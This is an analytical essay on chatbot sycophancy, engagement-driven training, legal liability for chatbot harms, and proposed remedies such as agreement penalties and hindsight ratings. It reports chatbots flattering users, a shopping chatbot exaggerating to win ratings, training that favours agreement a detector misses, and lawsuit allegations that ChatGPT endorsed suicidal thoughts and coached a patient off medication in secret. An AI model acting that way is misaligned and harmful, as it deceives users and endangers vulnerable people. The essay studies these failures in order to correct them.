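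Some evidence suggests that OpenAI also planned to rely on users' preferences. ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal article which says that the memo referred to user signals like those that had shaped GPT-4o. According to the article, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals had shown little improvement in science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals because the model did so well with users, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make it unsafe.

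OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite another protest. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates at about 100,000 people. That figure understates the model's appeal, since OpenAI had limited it to paying users, but it also shows that a loud protest can come from very few people. OpenAI was willing to lose some of them, but it had kept part of what they liked. It took their feedback about GPT-4o's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot was.

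### Subscriptions, advertising and agents

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". How easily a company can keep to such an aim depends partly on how it earns money. Suppose each message costs the company 1 cent to answer. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 500 messages brings in a profit of $15, while one who sends 3,000 loses the company $10. If the chatbot is instead free and earns 1.5 cents per message from advertisements, the lighter user brings in a profit of $2.50 and the heavier one $15.

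Subscriptions discourage a company from prolonging conversations, while advertising rewards it for doing so. But subscribers who stop visiting will probably cancel, so a company that sells subscriptions still gains when users feel they can't do without its assistant. Advertising also gives a company a reason to want users to trust answers that recommend an advertiser's product.

In December 2025, Altman told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He put the product's appeal ahead of new sources of revenue, which makes sense if a product with more users earns more.

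Agents carry out tasks such as booking a flight, so a company can judge them by completed tasks instead of minutes of conversation. Task completion is a better proxy when the user can see the result. A user will notice a ticket for the wrong day but, without watching the search, may never learn that the agent passed over a cheaper flight. El and Zou expect that buyers' agents may increasingly deal directly with sellers' agents. Sellers would then train their models to persuade other models, and the buyer might never read the sales pitch.

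Personal assistants also work better when they know more about the user. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes a May 2026 update that drew more on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user had connected it, Gmail. The update also let users see some of the information behind a personalised answer, and it cut unnecessary follow-up questions in casual advice, which fits OpenAI's claim that time spent isn't its main concern. But an assistant that has learned a lot about someone is harder to replace. In the two-company game, fewer users then switch, so a company has less to gain by flattering its rival's users and less to fear if its own users discover errors.

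### Market forces against flattery

User complaints can discourage companies from making chatbots flatter users, as they did in April 2025, but the complaints about GPT-5 had the opposite effect. A better test is whether people choose more flattery when they can compare chatbots. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Before deciding, some talked to an ordinary chatbot and others to one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.10).

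The ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning than if it opposed it. But it still made people more accurate on questions with a right answer, and on average it moved their choices away from their initial leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as was typical for these models, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones.

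This is good evidence that competition doesn't push companies to increase flattery without limit. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the market may have settled near the amount people like, which would fit their results. They didn't test a less sycophantic chatbot, so their results don't show whether a company would lose users by offering one. The decisions they studied were also mostly economic. People may want more support when they talk about their own lives, as in the experiment where most chose the sycophantic assistant.

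Business customers are harder to win over with flattery. A company that wants software to process insurance claims can run several models on old claims and count the errors before it signs a contract. This is close to the situation in which Collina and colleagues prove that competition works well. Caoui cites research finding that most firms use a single model for the vast majority of their work, so a provider that fails such a check could lose nearly all of a customer's business. But some businesses buy chatbots to talk to their own customers, and if they judge those chatbots by ratings or by the length of conversations, they give the provider a reason to optimise for the same proxies.

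Online platforms offer the best evidence that a company can gain users in the long run by giving up some engagement now. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected public evidence and the experience of staff from seven platforms. They agree that ranking posts by predicted engagement keeps more users than showing the newest posts first, but found that adding measures of quality often keeps even more.

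Facebook, for instance, removed some of its quality measures, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked trashy or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

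The platforms usually test a change for only one or two weeks before launch, which in both cases would have favoured the lower-quality version. A company therefore has to accept a temporary loss to get the benefit, and competition makes that harder. In October, OpenAI set its target of 5% more daily users by the end of December. Even if cutting flattery had brought a benefit as quickly as YouTube's change did, it might have come too late to count towards that target. There might also be no benefit at all, because people recognise clickbait much sooner than a flattering but wrong answer.

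## Whether the harm is unintended, and who answers for it

The best theoretical support for the claim that misplaced trust can arise without anyone wanting it is research on how selection can make science worse even when every scientist is honest. But selection is a better explanation of how a harmful design first appears than of why a company keeps it after learning of the harm. People who say chatbots harmed them or their relatives are now asking US courts to decide who is responsible, and many of their claims don't require proof that anyone meant harm.

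### A simulation in which nobody cheats

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated 100 laboratories whose scientists never cheat and never adjust their methods to get ahead. Laboratories that put more effort into avoiding false positives produce fewer of them, but also complete fewer studies. Only one in ten of the new hypotheses they test is true. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. At each step, an old laboratory closes and a new one copies the methods of a successful laboratory, with occasional small random changes.

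Two formulas drive the result. If W is the chance of detecting a true effect and e is effort, on a scale from 1 to 100, then:

false-positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

chance of starting a study at each step = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e

The laboratories begin with W = 0.8 and e = 75, so they have a false-positive rate of 5% and start a study in 62.5% of steps. Over 100 steps, such a laboratory publishes about 8 new findings, 36% of them false. A laboratory with the lowest possible effort has a false-positive rate of 67% and starts a study at every step. It publishes 68 findings, 88% of them false. Because new laboratories copy the ones that publish most, effort falls throughout the simulation and false findings become more common.

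Checking other laboratories' results slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a failed replication lowered the original laboratory's score by 100 times what the finding had added. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort eventually fell to its minimum. Careful laboratories could score higher on average under these rules, but the few careless ones that escaped detection scored highest of all, so their methods spread.

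### What carries over to product teams

This kind of selection happens when methods vary, the differences affect which methods survive, and the next generation inherits the survivors. Product teams meet all three conditions, with return visits taking the place of publications as the measure of success. Inheritance may even be stronger than in science, because a new version of a chatbot often starts from the previous winning version, while a new laboratory copies its parent imperfectly.

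The assumption that carelessness is rewarded is less secure. It is built into the simulation's formulas, but for chatbots it depends on what users like and notice. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked an especially sycophantic chatbot less than an ordinary one. Smaldino and McElreath also accept that scientists' careers depend on more than the number of papers they publish, and that rewards for quality can be enough to keep standards high. A company can reward quality too, by refusing to launch a model that fails an accuracy or sycophancy test.

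The simulation assumes that nobody can see where science is heading or change the rule for success. That doesn't hold for a company, because its chief executive can see where it is heading and change how it measures success. The simulation also ran for a million steps, while OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. With so few updates, managers have time to look at each result and ask why it won.

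### Rewards for what a company can measure

Real employees, unlike the simulated scientists, respond to incentives. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a strong reward for one task can be worse than none if employees also have a task that nobody can measure. If an hour of work is equally tiring on either task, an employee will do both only if both pay the same for an extra hour. Any bonus for the measured task therefore draws time away from the other. One of their examples is a teacher paid by pupils' test scores, who may neglect to encourage their curiosity and creative thinking.

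Suppose a team has 100 hours to divide between raising return visits and finding out whether users believe wrong answers. Let the benefit of each task be the square root of the hours spent on it, so that each extra hour adds less than the one before. An even split gives a total benefit of 14.1. If a bonus for return visits moves all 100 hours to that task, the total drops to 10, even though the team works just as hard and return visits rise.

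Employees in this account may mean no harm, but someone chose the bonus. OpenAI's target for daily users in late 2025 was broadly similar, though it isn't publicly known whether anyone's pay depended on it.

Discussions of AI safety usually divide harm into accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't want, and misuse, where a person uses it to do damage. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argue that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a third category, structural risk, which comes from the incentives and competition that shape many people's decisions.

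The idea applies well to misplaced trust, because replacing one team or one model would leave the pressure from rivals in place. It can also become an excuse if everyone involved blames that pressure. OpenAI gave up some popularity when it replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering default, so it still had a choice despite the competition.

### When a company already knows

Selection can preserve a well-known fault. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, published between 1960 and 2011. The average power to detect small effects was only 24%, and it hadn't improved, although a prominent paper had warned about the problem in 1962. No single person could have fixed this across science, but once a company's managers learn that a design is harming users, keeping it is their decision.

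At OpenAI, some of that knowledge dates from before ChatGPT. In 2020, the app Replika was using the company's technology to let people create chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

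This is strong evidence that people could have known about the danger, but weaker evidence about what the people who launched the sycophantic update in April 2025 knew. Krueger was describing a general danger, and OpenAI had hired thousands of people since the Replika debate, many from companies that try to keep users looking at a screen. The staff who approved the update may never have heard of that debate, but they did have more recent warnings, including the testers' objection to the update itself.

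OpenAI's later decisions are harder to attribute to ignorance. After withdrawing the update, it went back to a version that was also too sycophantic, and it later let paying users keep GPT-4o for months after replacing it. These choices had real benefits, but by then OpenAI was weighing those benefits against a known risk, so selection alone can't explain the choices.

### Choosing a measure is a decision

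In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) make a related argument about responsibility. They object to calling a model sycophantic, because a sycophant flatters people for advantage and a model has no interests to advance. They prefer "complacent", meaning that the model tends not to challenge users' claims. Well-meaning developers can produce a complacent model by rewarding short-term satisfaction, and others can do so deliberately, exploiting agreement to keep users engaged. Developers can also make a model less complacent by rewarding corrections.

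Germani and Spitale accept that the first of these cases happens, but they deny that complacency is a "neutral byproduct" of optimisation. A company that judges its product by retention and friendliness penalises disagreement, so complacency is predictable. They also point out that responsibility is spread across developers, platform owners and regulators, none of whom has full control.

OpenAI's history supports the claim that someone has to choose the measure, since return visits became important there because some people argued for them. In early 2023, the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used a product. They had previously judged their work by how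 impressive it was.

Still, a company can choose a measure without choosing all its effects. A city that rewards bus drivers for punctuality hasn't decided that they should drive past waiting passengers, but its responsibility changes if passengers complain and it keeps the reward unchanged. Germani and Spitale show that companies can't present their measures as facts of nature, but not that companies wanted users to trust wrong answers.

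### The claim of deliberate design

Some public officials go further. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, sued OpenAI. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The attorneys general also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, raise engagement and make people dependent. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June.

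The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, similarly alleged that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become, but that the company put continued engagement and session length ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025).

This position deserves serious consideration, because dependence may be how a company gets its return visits. Someone who wants a habit-forming product, and knows that it forms habits by making lonely people feel needed, can't easily call those people's dependence a side effect. One test is whether the company would have been just as pleased with equally frequent visits from users who weren't dependent. If so, the dependence was a side effect that the company may have tolerated. If the company's plan relied on users being unable to leave, dependence was part of the aim.

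Sycophancy alone can't show whether the harm was intended, since honest teams that selected models for user approval would produce it too. A company's later behaviour is more informative, but in OpenAI's case the evidence is mixed. The company made ChatGPT less flattering after the April update, then warmer again a few months later. That sequence is easier to explain as an attempt to balance safety against popularity than as a steady plan to create dependence, though internal documents could change this assessment.

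### Why the law does not require malice

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, and people can be negligent even with the best of motives. In a 1947 opinion, the US judge Learned Hand reasoned that failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

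For example, a sycophancy test might cost $500,000, including the delay to a launch, and prevent a 2% chance of $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $2 million, so skipping the test would be careless even if everyone involved believed the model was safe. Juries usually get a more general instruction about reasonable care, but the formula shows why foresight matters. A company that has been warned can't easily claim it thought the probability of harm was close to zero.

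Strict product liability depends even less on the company's state of mind. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took all reasonable care. In California, a design can count as defective if the product is less safe than ordinary users would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) predicts claims that AI companies "knew or should have known" about risks such as emotional dependency and the reinforcement of delusions.

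The Raines' original *Complaint* (2025) follows this pattern. It brings strict liability and negligence claims for both defective design and failure to warn, along with claims for unfair competition and wrongful death. None of these would fail merely because OpenAI had wanted no harm to come to Adam.

Intent matters more in some other parts of the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four other lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of violating a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. California also allows punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, only for malice, oppression or fraud. But malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety, so a plaintiff seeking punitive damages doesn't have to prove that the company intended harm.

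### The cases against chatbot makers

In February 2026, a California court coordinated the Raine case with 11 others in San Francisco. The cases all allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous because it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Families were still pursuing these claims on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

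OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it blames his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Krueger's account weakens the claim that the use was "unforeseeable", since five years earlier she had tested how OpenAI's technology answered people with suicidal thoughts. But showing that a type of harm was foreseeable doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which the plaintiffs must also show.

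A newer case concerns what OpenAI did after it knew about GPT-4o's flattery. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, the day before OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan to stop her medication, told her to keep the plan from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their argument that OpenAI's published rules firmly forbid reproducing copyrighted text but give less weight to guidance on medical advice. The parents conclude that the company knew how to build a stricter safeguard and chose not to.

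OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a discontinued model. If the allegations are true, the case is a close example of harm from misplaced trust, because Wan would have followed agreeable advice that she had no easy way to check. But the allegations don't show that the flattery OpenAI identified in April 2025 caused the advice. The company had changed GPT-4o since then, and other models can also give dangerous medical answers.

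Other lawsuits concern violence against third parties. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports on a lawsuit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that it could proceed despite a similar case in state court. The ruling concerned which court could hear the claims and didn't decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

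OpenAI has also asked a judge to dismiss 41 lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The company argues that the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects conversations with chatbots, and that it had no duty to alert the police. It also argues that ChatGPT is a changing online service and not a tangible product, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar argument in October about a shooting at Florida State University.

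If courts accept that ChatGPT isn't a product, the strict liability claims would probably fail. The negligence claims could survive, because service providers also have to take reasonable care. The free-speech defence could protect a chatbot's answers against both kinds of claim.

In the best-known case against another chatbot maker, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app offers fictional companions, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined to rule at that stage that its output was protected speech. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and several brought by other families, so no jury decided whether Character.AI had been careless or had deliberately made its companions hard to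 leave.

### What the social media trials add

Cases about social media have gone further. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people. They also claimed protection under the First Amendment and Section 230, a US law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post.

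In June, the judge rejected both arguments and let the verdict stand. The judge wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". According to Mondaq, Meta expects to win on appeal, so the ruling may be overturned.

Separating design from content is harder for a chatbot. Autoplay and infinite scroll, two features that plaintiffs blame for compulsive use, work the same way whatever a video shows, but a chatbot flatters through the words of its answers. A plaintiff could argue that the defect is the decision to reward approval during training, and that the flattering words are only its result. OpenAI could reply that a court can't punish that decision without punishing speech. But Section 230 should protect chatbot makers less than social media companies, because the model writes the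 answer itself instead of passing on another user's post.

The largest social media case came close to a decision about intent, but it ended in a settlement. A group of states accused Meta of having "intentionally designed" its products to be addictive, and a federal judge sent most of the dispute to trial (Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*). Several days into that trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the sum at $17.1 billion, while The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) puts it at more than $18 billion.

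A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' claims, ended in early November when Snap, the last remaining defendant, also settled (CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026)). Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and bad publicity, so even a large payment isn't evidence that they meant to cause addiction. The one verdict in the Los Angeles cases was for negligence, which is easier to prove than intent.

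### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

When an assistant flatters users and return visits rise, the company may have made an honest mistake, been careless or planned it. To tell which, an investigator would need to know what the company tested, who received warnings and when, and what the company changed afterwards.

| Evidence | Unplanned selection | Negligence | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
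| What the company tested | Approval and return visits, with no reason yet to suspect misplaced trust | The same measures, although it suspected a problem and had an affordable way to check | Dependence or misplaced trust, in order to choose versions that increased it |
| Who received warnings, and when | Nobody before the launch | People who could have delayed the launch but didn't look into the problem | People who understood the harm and saw it as useful to the business |
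| What changed afterwards | The company promptly fixed both the product and the way it chose new versions | It withdrew one version but kept choosing new ones in the same way | It restored or strengthened the feature because users had become dependent on it |

On the public evidence, the April 2025 launch fits the middle column best. OpenAI's own rules prohibited sycophancy, a rival had built a test for it three years earlier, and testers had objected beforehand. OpenAI responded better than that column implies, promising new tests and releasing a safer model in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. This judgement concerns care in general, and a court would also have to decide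 whether OpenAI owed a duty to a particular person and whether its carelessness caused that person's injury.

When a warning was given and who received it can matter as much as what it said. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the attacker's account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the account didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. If the plaintiffs are right, an investigator would want to know who received the recommendation, what reasons that person gave for rejecting it and whether the threshold existed at the time.

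The most useful records for judging intent would come from experiments in which the company could have had the same return visits with less harm. Suppose two versions of an assistant each bring back 60% of users after a month, but users accept 40% of wrong answers from one and 70% from the other. A team that had never measured acceptance might pick either. A team that knew both figures and chose the one with 70% acceptance would need another reason, such as lower cost or better answers. If team members gave no such reason in their messages and praised the version for making users less likely to check, that would be strong evidence of intent.

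## Measures and rules that could correct the selection

Selection favours whatever raises the score, so a company can correct it by changing the score or by refusing to launch versions that fail a separate test. Governments can also limit what companies build. Most of these remedies depend on measuring something harder to track than clicks, and several could leave flattery in place.

### A penalty for agreement during training

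Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty should be just large enough to stop training from making such answers more common.

Its size follows from the earlier formula, in which training multiplies an answer's probability by e^(βr), for reward r and training strength β. Let p be the share of a model's answers to a prompt that agree with the false belief before training. Write m₁ for the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ for its average among correcting ones. After training:

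share that agrees = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of each agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ). The share stays at p if the two averages are then equal, so e^(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀. Solving for λ gives their Theorem 6:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀

If every agreeing answer earns exactly one point more than every correcting one, the penalty is one point. When rewards vary, the penalty depends on the training strength, β. In the earlier example, all agreeing answers earn 1, while 95% of corrections earn 0 and the best 5% earn 3. The penalty is close to 0.85 under very gentle training, 0.33 at β = 1 and zero at β = 2, where training already favours the best corrections. A developer therefore can't reuse a penalty calculated for a different training strength.

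Shapira and colleagues also prove that this is the smallest correction that works. They measure its size by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical sets of probabilities and grows as they differ. When answers either agree or don't, the divergence from the ordinarily trained model has two parts, one from changing the overall share of agreement and one from changing the proportions among the agreeing answers or among the correcting ones. The penalty scales the probabilities of all agreeing answers by the same factor, so these proportions don't change and the second part is zero. The model therefore keeps whatever else it learned from the reward, such as a preference for clear corrections over confusing ones. The first part grows as the share falls further below the level that ordinary training would reach, so the smallest correction lowers the share exactly to p.

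The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that was there before, so a model that agreed 20% of the time still does. Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts that convey false beliefs. This holds average agreement steady but lets it rise on some prompts while it falls on others, so it would be little help if the harm is concentrated in a small group of vulnerable users.

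The method also needs a detector that reliably recognises both that the user's belief is false and that the answer endorses it. Developers could use another language model, a small classifier or the model's own internal activity. But an answer can support a belief without saying so, for instance by leaving out the evidence against it, and training will favour any form of support that the detector misses.

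Suppose 20% of answers agree, 14% openly and 6% subtly, and agreement earns one extra point. At β = 2, training without a penalty would raise agreement to 65%. With a one-point penalty and a detector that catches only open agreement, agreement would still rise to 42%, and about three quarters of it would be subtle. Open agreement would fall from 14% to 10%, so the developer's measure would show an improvement even though total agreement had doubled.

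Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a similar signal from the reward. It is still unknown whether the exact correction preserves more of the model's other abilities than a cruder one.

A company could also change who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because that person shares any misconceptions in the prompt. Thumbs-up buttons collect ratings in this way. Independent raters would be less likely to share the misconceptions, but they may still prefer an answer that sounds supportive.

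### Ratings after the consequences

A shopper who has just talked to a helpful-sounding chatbot doesn't yet know whether the television it recommended is any good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address this with *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). In training, one language model plays a customer who questions a chatbot about three products and chooses one or none. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television lacks the required resolution, before the simulated customer rates the chatbot.

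A chatbot can raise its immediate ratings by exaggerating, because those ratings depend on what the customer expects. It can't raise later ratings this way if they are based on simulated outcomes and the simulation ignores the chatbot's claims. Liang and colleagues show that this holds even if the simulated outcomes are partly wrong. Those errors would still train the chatbot incorrectly, but they wouldn't reward it for misleading people.

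They then tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 people in a simulated shop. Participants asked about a required feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
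| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The actual benefit was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it was the lowest available price divided by the price paid. On average, people who used the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing. Yet an A/B test of immediate satisfaction would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots.

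The result is strong for shopping, where a product either has a feature or lacks it. The researchers had a table of the right answers, which doesn't exist for advice about a marriage. The chatbot's replies were also written in advance, and participants could ask for only a few kinds of information. Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks, but a standard sycophancy score (lower is better) barely changed, from 0.685 for the original model to 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on later ones.

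A company could skip the simulation and ask real users a month later whether the advice had worked. That would catch only the errors that come to light within the month.

### Predicting long-term outcomes

Companies rarely wait long enough to see whether a change helped. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from economics for estimating late results from early ones. An analyst first uses past records to learn how several early measures predict a later outcome. The analyst then predicts that outcome for everyone in a new experiment and compares the groups' average predictions.

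For example, past records might show that users are 2 percentage points more likely to still subscribe a year later for each extra session in their first week, and 5 points less likely for each complaint. If a new version adds half a session and 0.1 complaints per user, the predicted effect is a rise of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 percentage points in the chance of still subscribing after a year.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Assignment to the versions must be random, or as good as random after adjusting for known differences. The early measures must capture every way the change affects the later outcome. The link between the early measures and the later outcome must be the same in the past records as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme and found that estimates from six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare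 closely matched the programme's measured effects over nine years.

A flattering assistant is likely to break the second assumption. Someone who signs a bad contract on its advice may use it as often and complain as little in the first week as someone who got good advice. The method also forecasts only the outcome the company chooses. If that outcome is subscriptions a year later, a more accurate forecast makes the company better at selecting for retention, whether or not users' trust is justified.

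Experience at other online companies suggests that longer tests would usually lead to the same decisions as shorter ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who mostly agreed that effects rarely change direction over time. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concluded that the benefits of faster testing there outweighed the loss of reliability.

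But the workshop listed changes to content quality among the exceptions, and accuracy is the nearest equivalent for a chatbot. When Facebook stopped sending its less relevant notifications, people spent less time on the site at first, but a year later they were spending more time there than the comparison group. Sigerson and colleagues think changes to a chatbot's model or system prompt may have a similar problem.

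They also describe how a metric that predicts later activity can stop doing so once a team optimises for it. A team might notice that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but the reason it used to predict later activity would be gone. They mainly advise running at least a few long experiments, because only these can show whether the forecasts are right.

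### Asking people what they want

People's considered preferences may be a better guide than their clicks. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking put first and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. They asked the users about each post, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

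Twitter's engagement ranking showed users more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24) than the newest posts did. Users liked the political posts it selected less, by 0.18 standard deviations, although Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. For political posts, therefore, engagement did not match what users said they wanted. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same posts by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility both fell.

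Most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers saw fewer posts from people they disagreed with. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, so a platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from opponents. The drawback is still serious for chatbots. Asking people what they want can reduce content that they look at despite disliking it, but it protects them less against agreement, which they often want and rate as higher in quality.

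Stated preferences are also scarce compared with clicks, and an advertising-funded company has little reason to use them if people then spend less time on its service. Milli and colleagues think some compromise is possible, since several platforms have improved retention by giving survey answers some weight alongside engagement.

### Raising benefit without measuring it

A company may be able to help users without measuring how much they benefit. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) proves this for a simple model of a recommendation system. On each visit, a user sees two items and picks one or neither. Popular items suit everyone moderately well. Niche items are worth a lot to a few people and are a poor choice for the rest. If one person in ten loves them, for instance, they are worth 9 to that person and −1 to each of the other nine, so their average value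 is zero.

When few enough users love niche items, a platform gets the most engagement by never showing them, but then it never learns which users would love them. Besbes and colleagues describe an alternative policy that shows each user one niche item and one popular item and records which the user picks. It keeps offering the niche item to users who keep choosing it and shows the others only popular items. If the company values each future visit at 99% of the one before, this policy raises users' total benefit by 53.4% and lowers engagement by 0.12%. A company that cares only about the current visit would lose 10.6% of engagement, so the loss is small only for a company that gives future visits a lot of weight.

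A chatbot could similarly offer an encouraging answer beside a critical one and learn which users prefer criticism. That would help people who want to hear about their mistakes but rarely get the chance. It wouldn't protect those who trust flattery, because the model is based on the assumption that people choose the best option for them among those they see. If users choose the flattering answer because they wrongly think it is more accurate, the policy will learn to give them more flattery.

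### Counting the wrong answers that users accept

The most direct remedy is to measure over-reliance and make it a guardrail metric, one that a new version must not worsen, whatever it gains elsewhere. A company would find the wrong answers in a sample of conversations and count how many users accepted. It would also have to count the right answers users accepted, because otherwise a version could pass by making people doubt everything.

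The main obstacle is the number of answers that somebody has to check. Suppose users accept 30% of wrong answers from the current version, and the company wants to detect a rise to 32%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. These choices give the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

wrong answers needed per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.68) / 0.02² ≈ 8,400

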